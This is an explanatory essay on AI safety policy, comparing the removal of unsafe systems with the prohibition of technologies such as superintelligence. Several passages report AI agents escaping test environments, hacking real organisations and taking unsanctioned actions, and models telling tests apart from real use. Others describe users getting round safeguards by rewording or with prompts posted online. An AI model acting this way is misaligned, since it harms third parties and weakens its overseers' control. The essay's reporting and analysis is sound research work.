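# Should AI safety policy remove unsafe systems or prohibit the technology?

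## The two aims and the terms needed to compare them

Safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) can have two aims. One is to stop anyone from building or using unsafe AI systems while allowing the technology to continue. The other is to stop anyone from developing a given kind of AI at all. Older technologies offer an example of each. In March 2019, aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. Airlines kept flying other aircraft, and the MAX returned to service after Boeing changed its flight-control software. By contrast, Britain's Human Reproductive Cloning Act of 2001 made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. The ban applied even if a clinic could prove its technique reliable.

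The same two aims for AI can be called removal and prohibition. Removal means that AI development continues, but any system that falls below a safety standard stays out of use until its developer fixes it. Prohibition means that nobody may build a stated kind of AI, however careful the builder. That kind is usually superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human performance in essentially all cognitive tasks. An official enforcing removal has to judge whether a system is dangerous, while one enforcing a prohibition has to judge whether it belongs to the forbidden kind, which may be no easier. The difference is sharper for developers, who can repair and resubmit a system after a removal order but not after a prohibition.

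### From training to release

Most of the dispute concerns general-purpose AI, which can perform many kinds of task rather than one specialised function. Its core is a model, a very large network of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An algorithm, rather than a person, sets these numbers, which are called weights or parameters. During training, it adjusts them whenever the model makes a mistake, until the model's performance improves (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2023) put the number of these small adjustments in the quintillions or more. He said that developers then train a language model further on conversations that people are paid to write, and after that on people's rankings of the model's answers. This further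 training makes harmful answers rarer but does not eliminate them. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces a working model that nobody fully understands. An aircraft inspector can look for a cracked part, but engineers can examine every weight in a model and still learn little about why it behaves as it does. They therefore depend heavily on testing, in which they give the model tasks, including dangerous ones, and observe what it does. Test results do not reliably predict behaviour in the world, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Testing can also cause harm. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, complained in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that companies'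 models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

The next stage is usually internal deployment, in which the company uses the model for its own coding and research, perhaps before anyone outside knows it exists. A rule that applies only from public release does not cover this stage. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups therefore called, in a letter to Senate leaders, for more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally".

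A company can release a model to the public in two ways, which differ in how easily the model can later be removed. It can host the model, keeping the weights on computers it controls while customers send in requests. The company can then monitor use, tighten the safeguards or switch the service off. Or it can publish the weights, so that anyone may download, copy and run the model. Nobody can recall such an open-weight model, its safeguards are easier to strip out, and people can run it unmonitored. An order to withdraw a hosted model can go to the company, but an order to withdraw an open-weight model would have to reach thousands of recipients, many of them unknown.

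### Model, system, use and capability

A model is the trained network alone. A system is the model together with its tools, safeguards, access rules and operators. The same model can run in a chat service that declines to discuss pathogens and in an agent (a program that acts with little supervision) that has the passwords to a company's servers. These are two systems with very different risks. A use is what someone does with a system, such as translating a contract or defrauding a pensioner.

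A capability is something the model can do if someone asks it or modifies it, even if nobody ever does. For example, Russell told the senators about researchers who used an AI system designed for discovering medicines to design poisons instead. In under six hours it produced forty thousand candidate molecules, including some it rated more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. The system had this capability even though its ordinary use was medical. A rule on uses would punish whoever made the poison, and a rule on systems would require controls on who may run the program and for what. A capability prohibition would forbid building any system that can design poisons, including the medical one.

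The example also shows the difference between hazard and risk. A hazard is a source of possible harm, so the program's ability to design nerve agents is a hazard wherever the program is kept. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, so the same program might carry a small risk in a locked laboratory and a large one on a public website. Any safety standard has to set an acceptable risk, which is the level of risk it allows. It also needs a burden of proof, a rule on who must show what before an activity may start or must stop.

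The bills repeatedly use the terms "frontier model" and "superintelligence." A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable at the time, so the label shifts to newer models every few months. Superintelligence has no settled legal meaning, and some drafts apply the term to systems far less capable than the definition above requires.

### The legal instruments, from mildest to most severe

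1. A disclosure duty obliges developers to publish or report what they are doing and leaves the decision to build or release with them. California enacted one in 2025, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also known as SB 53. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, holds that the way California implements it will affect AI governance well outside the state. Such laws lean on safety frameworks, the documents in which a company sets out how it plans to manage risks as its models improve. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025.

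2. A standard sets a level of safety that a system must reach. If its demands rise with the risk, and it permits whatever meets them, it is a risk-based standard. Much of the quarrel is over who writes it. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers want the government to do so, with binding force, because in their view companies have broken public trust too often to set their own rules.

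3. A licence turns the default around: the activity is unlawful until a regulator approves it, and the developer carries the burden of proof. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, remark that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

4. Withdrawal takes out of use a system that people already have. It normally hits one product and not an industry, but it hits customers who have come to rely on it. Russell asked in 2023 for basic safety requirements whose violation would lead to removal from the market. According to Brookings' *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, the current administration has used export-control powers to impose a "kill switch" in an episode involving Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable. An order that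 blocks a release is the same instrument applied a step earlier.

5. A moratorium stops an activity for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. In the second case it is a conditional prohibition. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose one for advanced AI development, to last until a new federal agency is running and has clear rules in place.

6. A permanent ban has no exit written into it, and only a new law can lift it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want this for superintelligence, in the same bill as the moratorium.

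The first four instruments serve removal and the last two serve prohibition, at least nominally. The ranking by severity is rough, because a week's moratorium burdens a developer less than a demanding standard does, and a licence that no applicant can obtain stops as much as a ban.

### Who leans which way

Some would regulate only how AI is used. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), compares AI to a hammer: the law punishes a person who hurts someone with one, and legislators have written no separate code on how to make hammers. The firm adds that rules on development would burden small companies without changing whether a fraudster is liable. British ministers took a similar position in a 2022 policy paper, which said that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie,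 Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces that policy and concludes that Britain now also needs a regulator for the most advanced development. In March 2026, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* advised Congress against creating any new federal rulemaking body for AI. Nine months later, Hashim and colleagues described an administration that in practice approves releases, which fits poorly with that advice.

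Others want minimum standards backed by a regulator, which could extend to licences. They include Schiff, Russell and the signers of the September letter to the Senate, who asked for binding standards and mandatory independent audits but did not use the word licence. OpenAI once held this view too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the company's open support for licensing powerful frontier models around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023.

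A third group wants superintelligence prohibited until someone shows it to be safe. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be developed safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports developing it. Under the second condition, even a flawless technical demonstration would not be enough if the public still objected. The statement appeared on 22 October 2025 and has gathered more than 71,000 signatures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon among the first signers, which gives some idea of the group's political range.

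Sanders and Casar go further and would prohibit superintelligence permanently. A guest commentary for RUSI, the British defence and security institute, argues for a ban in Britain first and then a coalition of states to extend it worldwide, because no state gains from a technology nobody can control. Not everyone who supports a permanent ban believes it should be permanent. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill in a personal capacity, called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future".

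People and organisations do not always fit into one group. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the call for a prohibition, also signed the September letter asking for standards and audits. Another signer of that letter, the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse their proposed ban. Its chief executive told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary" (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). A person can consistently support removal for today's systems and prohibition for a later kind. The disagreement is mostly over whether removal will still work when that later kind arrives.

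### Why the choice matters in late 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February and based on evidence from before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Later events make that judgement look dated, though nothing that severe has happened. In September, the letter to the Senate cited a summer of incidents in which models escaped human oversight and broke into computer systems. In early December, the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography standards, after OpenAI and Anthropic had each found mathematical weaknesses in encryption now in use while testing unreleased models. In the terms set out above, these capabilities appeared before public release, a stage that many rules do not yet cover.

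Draft bills in Congress reflect both aims. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It joined Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Jacobs, the Republican Celeste Maloy and the Democrat Don Beyer. All three are mainly about removing unsafe systems, since they would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One clause of the SAFE AI Act comes closer to prohibiting the technology. It would let the regulator require companies to keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, which Hashim and colleagues think could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

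The Sanders–Casar bill, unveiled on 23 September, is the proposed prohibition. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, though Democrats take control in January. None of the four proposals is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only 18 months after passage, but the Commerce Secretary would have an emergency power to halt a model almost immediately.

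## What a rule can be aimed at: uses, systems, models, capabilities or companies

An emergency power to halt a model, like the one in the SAFE AI Act, applies to the model itself. Congress could instead regulate what people do with a model, the products that contain it, the abilities it may have, or the company that trains it. The thing a rule governs is its regulatory target. A badly chosen target can leave something dangerous in use while forbidding something harmless, whether the rule removes unsafe systems or prohibits a technology.

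Suppose a company releases a general-purpose model and three customers use it. A publisher uses it to write children's stories, an employer to rank job applicants, and a criminal to write malware, meaning software that breaks into or damages computers. A rule could be aimed at the use, the system, the model, the capability or the company, and each choice would lead to a different rule that affects the three customers differently.

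| Target | Example of a rule | Publisher | Employer | Criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Employers must test AI hiring tools for bias | No effect | Must test the tool | No effect; computer-crime law applies, usually after the attack |
| System | Every product built on the model must pass safety tests | Tests the story app for unsuitable content | Tests the hiring tool for bias | Meets safeguards on a hosted service, but none on a downloaded copy |
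| Model | The developer must test the model before release | No duty | No duty, though the developer's tests may miss bias in this particular tool | May find that the model refuses, unless rewording or retraining gets round the refusal |
| Capability | Nobody may build a model that can write working malware | Loses the model | Loses the model | Loses the model, as do security staff who test defences with it |
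| Company | Developers that spend over $1 billion a year must control the risks of their work | No direct effect | No direct effect | Meets better-guarded models from large developers, and can turn to a small one |

### Uses

Existing law covers much of what criminals do with AI. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses observed that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or the newest device. a16z reasons the same way when it compares AI to a hammer.

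*Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) explains why new technologies still generate new laws. Technologies trouble lawyers when they let people do things they could not do before. The electric can opener required no legal change, but in vitro fertilisation created an embryo outside the body, which earlier lawmakers had not anticipated. New conduct may call for a special law, perhaps a ban. It may also leave people unsure whether an old rule applies, be wrongly covered or excluded by a rule whose drafters never imagined it, or remove the reason an old rule existed.

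A common remedy is technology-neutral drafting, in which a statute describes conduct or harm without naming a technology. Bennett Moses thought this worked for existing technologies but failed as they changed. She put more trust in agencies, courts and law reform bodies that keep revising the rules, and returned to the subject in a 2013 article subtitled *Problems with 'Technology' as a Regulatory Target*. *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021) recommends studying how AI changes society as well as regulating single applications. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) opposes all new statutes aimed at particular technologies, arguing that legislators forecast technology badly and that early laws invite biased enforcement and capture by industry. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) found no existing definition of "artificial intelligence" good enough to set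 a law's scope. He would have drafters start from a specific risk and name the technical approach, application or capability that causes it.

Rules on use can also cover much more than their drafters intend. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a material effect on a person's access to jobs, loans and services. Because "decision" included the small choices that lead up to a large one, an employer might have needed an assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Using a language model to draft the job description might have required one too.

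Some dangers arise before anyone uses the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if training makes a model deceptive, its users can seldom detect the fault and may be the people it deceives. A regulator can reasonably ask an employer to check a hiring tool for bias, but not to discover whether the underlying model would blackmail its users.

### Models

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the obvious alternative, regulating the model itself, usually works badly. They start with an older kind of AI, built for a single task such as scoring loan applications. Tools for lending, hiring and tenant screening all help someone make decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness and explanation, and one set of rules can cover them all.

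A general-purpose model has no such common purpose. The children's stories raise questions about age-appropriate content and creative rights, the hiring tool about discrimination and the malware about security. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size or the computation used to train it. Regulators like such features because they are easy to measure, but they reveal little about any particular harm. Wang and colleagues think rules based on them end up covering a lot but having little substance.

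Testing has the same problem. An evaluator can test a model that predicts loan defaults by comparing its predictions with the outcomes of past cases held back for the test, and others can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, so evaluators measure broad abilities such as reasoning, but the results may do little to help an employer predict how the model will rank applicants. Customers then change the model's behaviour with further training and instructions. Wang and colleagues therefore criticise SB 1047, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to assess whether a model could cause critical harm before releasing it, and so before they could know how people would deploy it.

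Those later changes also make it harder to assign responsibility. Under American product liability law, the supplier of a component is generally liable for an injury only if the component was defective or the supplier played a substantial part in building it into the product. Courts can apply that rule to a car's brakes, but they will struggle to apply it to a model that a customer has retrained, because nobody can cleanly separate the developer's contribution from the customer's. Wang and colleagues still do not excuse developers, because a few powerful companies control what they release and everyone downstream depends on them.

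A rule aimed at one technique also encourages people to switch to another. European law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA, a method of inserting or altering genes. Seed producers turned to using chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, a method that achieves similar commercial results and may be at least as risky.

Even so, Wang and colleagues accept rules on a technology as a last resort, under three conditions:

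- Rules on conduct must be demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology or its configuration.
- The benefits of the rule must outweigh its harms.

They use nuclear power as an example of where relying on penalties after harm is impractical. Penalties after a meltdown do not remove the contamination, so nuclear regulation controls materials and facilities in advance. They think the possibility of AI-assisted biological weapons, or of people losing control of advanced systems, calls for preventive rules as well.

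This is an important concession to supporters of prohibition. A ban on superintelligence is a rule on a technology, and its supporters can argue with some force that no penalty would help after a loss of control. It is harder for them to show that the danger is plausible enough and that the ban would do more good than harm, because disasters of this kind have little or no historical record. The three conditions also do not by themselves favour a ban over other preventive rules, such as the licensing and inspection that nuclear regulators mostly use for reactors.

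### Is safety a property of the model?

The choice between aiming a rule at models and aiming it at systems rests on a dispute about whether anyone can call a model safe without knowing where it will run. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a harmful link. The email may mention only an urgent deadline, because the harm is in the linked web page, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write ordinary emails too. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would need to ask concerns ordinary biology.

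Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks arrive, for example in email scanners and lists of malicious addresses. They would also have the companies that host models monitor accounts, because misuse is easier to detect across hundreds of requests from one customer than in a single request. They make an exception for outputs that are harmful however they are used, such as sexual images of children. They originally included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. A developer can still make the model refuse to generate any nude images, which inconveniences users far less than refusing to write any emails.

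The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where it runs, and that blanket statements excluding either kind are unhelpful. The positions are closer than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor never called work on models useless. But O'Keefe's qualification is important for open-weight models, because people can run them unmonitored and the developer's only protection is what it trained into the weights.

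The 2024 essay is also mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that its argument applies less strongly to accidents. The argument largely does not cover recent incidents. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems and people across ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The testers had not asked for these actions, so the models' own tendencies contributed. The surrounding system also contributed, because an agent with no connection to the outside world could not have taken them.

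An official should decide what to remove based on which of the two causes is the main one. If the fault is in the employer's hiring tool, withdrawing the tool is enough, and the model's publisher can carry on. But a fault in the model's weights is passed on to every product built on the model, so an order against one product leaves the others running with the same fault.

### Capabilities

A rule on capabilities can act earlier than a rule on uses. Evaluators can test for a capability before release, as Schwab and colleagues note, whereas officials can enforce a ban on a use only after somebody has misbehaved. But somebody has to look for the capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous property triggers legal duties, developers gain a reason not to search for it, and for now the public depends heavily on their searches. Such properties may also emerge partway through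 training, when they are hardest to measure. Compulsory testing by outsiders would reduce the incentive to avoid searching, provided the outsiders had enough access and time.

A government can also block models without saying what it objects to. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. This is a serious defect in a policy of removal, because developers cannot know what to fix if they cannot tell whether the government objects to a capability, a missing safeguard or the company itself.

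### Companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the developer the main target. In their comparison, AI developers look more like banks than drug manufacturers, because they keep changing their models and the systems around them. American regulators approve medicines product by product, and a pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later. A bank's mistakes, however, can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much financial regulation applies to the institution.

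Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative. They leave open how strict the rules would be for covered companies, which could range from only disclosing their riskiest activities at regular intervals to undergoing constant inspection, as nuclear plants do.

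A rule on companies covers dangers that a rule on models would miss. A foreign government might steal a valuable training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models might also be more dangerous together than apart, for instance if a highly capable agent lacks sensitive biological knowledge and a weaker model has it. Regulators would also not have to decide when a model counts as new. A law that attaches duties to each new model has to settle this, because developers constantly retrain, combine and adjust models.

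A company might try to evade a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to fail because courts and regulators already treat commonly controlled companies as one in banking and labour law, and because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier. They admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to smaller developers. Strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. Ball and Ramakrishnan would at least invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from attack.

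Regulating companies makes most sense while the danger is concentrated in a few of them. A regulator with authority over a developer could order it either to repair a system or to abandon a line of research, so this approach allows for both removal and prohibition. But a ban on superintelligence that covered only today's largest spenders would allow a cheaper project to build it.

### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

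Governments have so far mostly prohibited uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues examined the European Union and nineteen national jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. None has a frontier AI developer, so the United States and China are excluded. The researchers collected laws, guidance, national strategies and unpassed bills up to 30 July 2026, but left out defence and national security.

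Of the 127 prohibitions identified as relevant to general-purpose AI, 90 forbid a use, 24 forbid a capability, and 13 forbid an outcome, meaning a harmful result regardless of how the system was designed or what its user intended. About half of the bans on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth (roughly five) of the bans on capabilities. The United Arab Emirates accounts for ten of the 24 capability bans.

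No prohibition in the sample defines a capability threshold, so a developer could not tell from the text when a model had become illegal. The rules on loss of control take different forms. Ethics documents in the Emirates say that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, while the Australian state of New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and a working kill switch. India's guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking capability. None of the twenty had a capability ban that would have stopped anyone from building the model that wrote the malware.

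Enforcement is also weak. About 56% of the prohibitions do not specify who would detect a breach. Absolute bans lack a means of detection more often than conditional ones (27 of 39 have none), largely because they appear in criminal statutes and ethics charters that rely on complaints or ordinary policing.

These counts do not show that governments weighed capability bans and rejected them. A clause in a voluntary guide counts the same as an article of the EU's AI Act, and bans are most common where they could be added to existing criminal or online-safety law. These governments also have little control over the stage at which a frontier model acquires its capabilities, because the developers are based elsewhere.

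### Facial recognition

A ban on facial recognition could stop mass surveillance or stop people from unlocking their phones, depending on what it targets. A phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's stored face, while a police camera network can compare every passer-by with a list of thousands of people. The matching software may be similar, but the consequences for the public are very different.

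In 2019 San Francisco barred its own departments, including the police, from obtaining or using facial recognition. City officials then realised that the ordinance had made many of their work phones unlawful, because iPhones came with face unlocking, and the city amended it that December. The ban targeted one class of user and never applied to private companies or residents. But because it covered what departments could own as well as what they could do, it also prohibited phones with a harmless feature that staff might never have switched on.

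The EU's AI Act bans particular uses of AI. It forbids police to identify people remotely and in real time in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, police normally need prior approval from a court or independent authority. The ban doesn't cover phone unlocking, because the Act distinguishes confirming that someone is who they claim to be from picking strangers out of a crowd. The same article forbids anyone to build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet, which is closer to a rule on how to build a system. These and related bans, such as one on inferring political opinions from biometric data, form the largest body of binding AI prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues found.

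Some critics want facial recognition banned altogether. Wang and colleagues cite Hartzog and Selinger, who argue that its mere existence is uniquely dangerous, partly because of the face's role in identity and social life. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, describe a related fear that, without an immediate ban, people will grow so dependent on the technology that they accept its harms as a necessary part of progress. Events in New Orleans lend this some support. The city banned police use in 2020 and allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, which was easy because the technology had remained on sale. A capability ban would have made that reversal much harder, but it would also have taken face unlocking away from everyone.

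### Autonomous weapons

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Some have existed for decades, including ship defences that shoot down incoming missiles. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed that states forbid autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, and those designed or used to attack people. States would regulate the rest by limiting the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, keeping the weapons away from civilians, and requiring that a person be able to intervene and switch them off. Ships could still use missile defences within these limits.

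The words "designed or used" cover both a weapon's intended target and its actual one, which can differ because the same drone might attack an empty radar station or a group of soldiers. A rule on design alone would miss a weapon that its operator had redirected, while a rule on use alone would let states stockpile weapons built to hunt people. Crootof and Ard describe an older approach in the laws of war, the ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury. Because that ban names an effect rather than a technology, it applies to weapons invented after states accepted it and discourages investment in anything that might later fall under it. But its breadth also gives governments more room to argue about what it covers.

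The Red Cross and the UN Secretary-General jointly called in 2023 for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the UN General Assembly for further consultations, while Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Those talks were meant to produce elements of a possible instrument in time for a review conference scheduled for November 2026. As of early December 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, and the general laws of war still apply to them as to any other weapon.

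## What it means to call an AI system unsafe

An official who wants to remove unsafe AI systems needs a test for "unsafe", and the developer who loses a product will dispute the result. Three obvious tests are whether the system has caused harm, whether it fails a specification (a written statement of what it must and must not do), and whether its risk exceeds an accepted level.

If officials wait for a system to cause harm before calling it unsafe, they don't have to predict anything, but they act too late for the people harmed, and sometimes nobody notices the harm for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions when the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected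 them. One break-in happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed the relevant transcripts. A harm test is also too broad if officials apply it literally, because they would have to call every car unsafe on the grounds that cars kill people every day, and few of us would agree.

An inspector can check a system against a specification before anyone is hurt, and if the system fails, the developer knows what to repair. But a specification can leave out the problem that later causes harm. Regulators had certified the 737 MAX before either crash. The gaps are larger for general-purpose AI, because nobody can list everything people will ask it to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a rule that a system must never take an action that could plausibly harm a person. To check compliance rigorously,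 an inspector would need formal definitions of harm and causation, which are hard to write.

A risk test covers harm that has not happened yet and faults that nobody has listed, but it requires people to estimate the risk and decide how much is too much.

The three tests can give different results for the same model. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. It therefore failed the specification test and arguably the harm test. Yet that summer Anthropic rated as low the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe through misalignment (roughly, acting in ways a reasonable, fully informed person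 would object to), and outside reviewers agreed.

### Manheim's metal rod

David Manheim, who writes on AI risk, argues that people who call today's models safe have misunderstood the word. The maker of a metal rod, for example, rates it for a certain load, for a certain time, within a range of temperatures, and an engineer can test each of these. The rod may pass for one use and fail for another, because the requirements come from the structure it will be part of.

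Language models have no such rating. Developers and outside testers look for known kinds of failure, often by red-teaming, which in AI means trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. Manheim thinks this is useful exploration but cannot establish safety, because there is no agreed requirement to test the model against. On this view, a released model is unsafe unless its developer has stated what people can safely use it for, verified that it meets a relevant standard for that use, and told them not to use it for anything else.

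A sympathetic critic objected that a rod that meets the safety standard for a car part would be just as strong, and the car just as safe, if nobody had written the standard. The difference is that fitting the rod would then be reckless, because the mechanic would have no good grounds for trusting it. The critic added that a standard helps only if it is reasonable, and that any attempt to define "reasonable" ends up relying on somebody's judgement.

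Manheim replied that the main point had been about people's claims and their confidence in them, and conceded that the original argument had not made this clear. Little disagreement seems to remain after that. "Unsafe" describes the rod, while "not shown to be safe" describes what we know about it. Legislators should still care about the difference because it determines who bears the burden of proof. A law against unsafe systems requires the regulator to find a danger, whereas a law against systems not shown to be safe requires the developer to produce evidence, so a harmless model could fail it for lack of documentation.

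### How much risk, and who decides

The simplest way to combine the likelihood and severity of a harm is to multiply them. Suppose an AI system gives each of 100 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. That toll could reflect about 100 separate accidents a year that each kill one person, or a one-in-a-million annual chance of a single event that kills all 100 million. The expected toll and the risk to each person are the same in both cases, but hardly anyone would consider the two systems equally acceptable.

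Safety engineers distinguish individual risk, the yearly chance that a given person dies, from societal risk, which concerns events that kill many people. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West trace the distinction to Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought democracies weighed both kinds of risk, while autocracies and armies gave too much weight to societal risk.

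Stuart Russell's proposal would address the problem by setting more than one limit. In NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he urged governments to examine the risks and "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence". A government could then tolerate a fairly high rate of minor errors, a much lower rate of deaths and a tiny chance of mass death. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar tool, the societal risk curve, which shows how often per year society will accept events of each size.

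Russell wants governments to choose the acceptable levels of risk because the choice is about values. An engineer can estimate that a system will kill ten people a year, but has no special authority to say that ten is acceptable. Starr likewise held that in a democracy the technologist's job ends with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much is acceptable. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to set the level, and they admit that this could take years or decades. That delay is a serious drawback when companies release new models every few months, although a government could set a provisional limit sooner and revise it.

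### What a numerical limit demands

Suppose a government did set a limit, and a developer wanted to show by testing alone that its system met it. Let p be the system's true failure rate, the fraction of trials in which it does something forbidden. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A tester who sees no failures in n trials can rule out any failure rate p that would have made that result very unlikely. The usual cut-off is 5%, so the tester solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty test programmes of this length would finish without a failure.

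The table shows how many trials without a failure each limit requires. The first four limits are the highest failure rates allowed at the four safety integrity levels, a scale that engineers use for protective equipment such as emergency shutdown systems. The last is on the order of the limit that aviation regulators apply to catastrophic failures.

| Highest accepted failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time, at one hour per trial, run one after another |
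|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 (level 1) | 30 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100 (level 2) | 300 | 12 days |
| 1 in 1,000 (level 3) | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 (level 4) | 30,000 | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

Software can be tested faster, since a developer can run thousands of copies at once and finish 30,000 trials in an afternoon. But three billion hour-long trials would still take 100,000 copies more than three years. If one of n trials fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so meeting a limit of 1 in 10,000 then takes about 47,000 trials. If the developer retrains the model to fix the fault, the result is strictly speaking a new system, and testing has to start again.

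People often overestimate what a clean record proves. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, and infer that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That inference is fair but weak, because a car that failed exactly once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure. Reaching 95% confidence would take three million miles without a failure. Even if Mythos 5 had behaved perfectly in all 43 of the UK institute's runs, the result would have ruled out only failure rates above about 7%.

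The limit also needs a definition of one trial. Even a strict-sounding limit of one failure in 10,000 conversations would allow 10,000 failures a day in a service that handled 100 million conversations daily.

### Why AI tests break the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. This can happen even when testers are careful, because a failure rate is an average over some set of inputs, and an attacker does not choose inputs at random. If one prompt in a billion produces a dangerous answer, the average failure rate is very low, but others can use that prompt once somebody finds it and posts it online.

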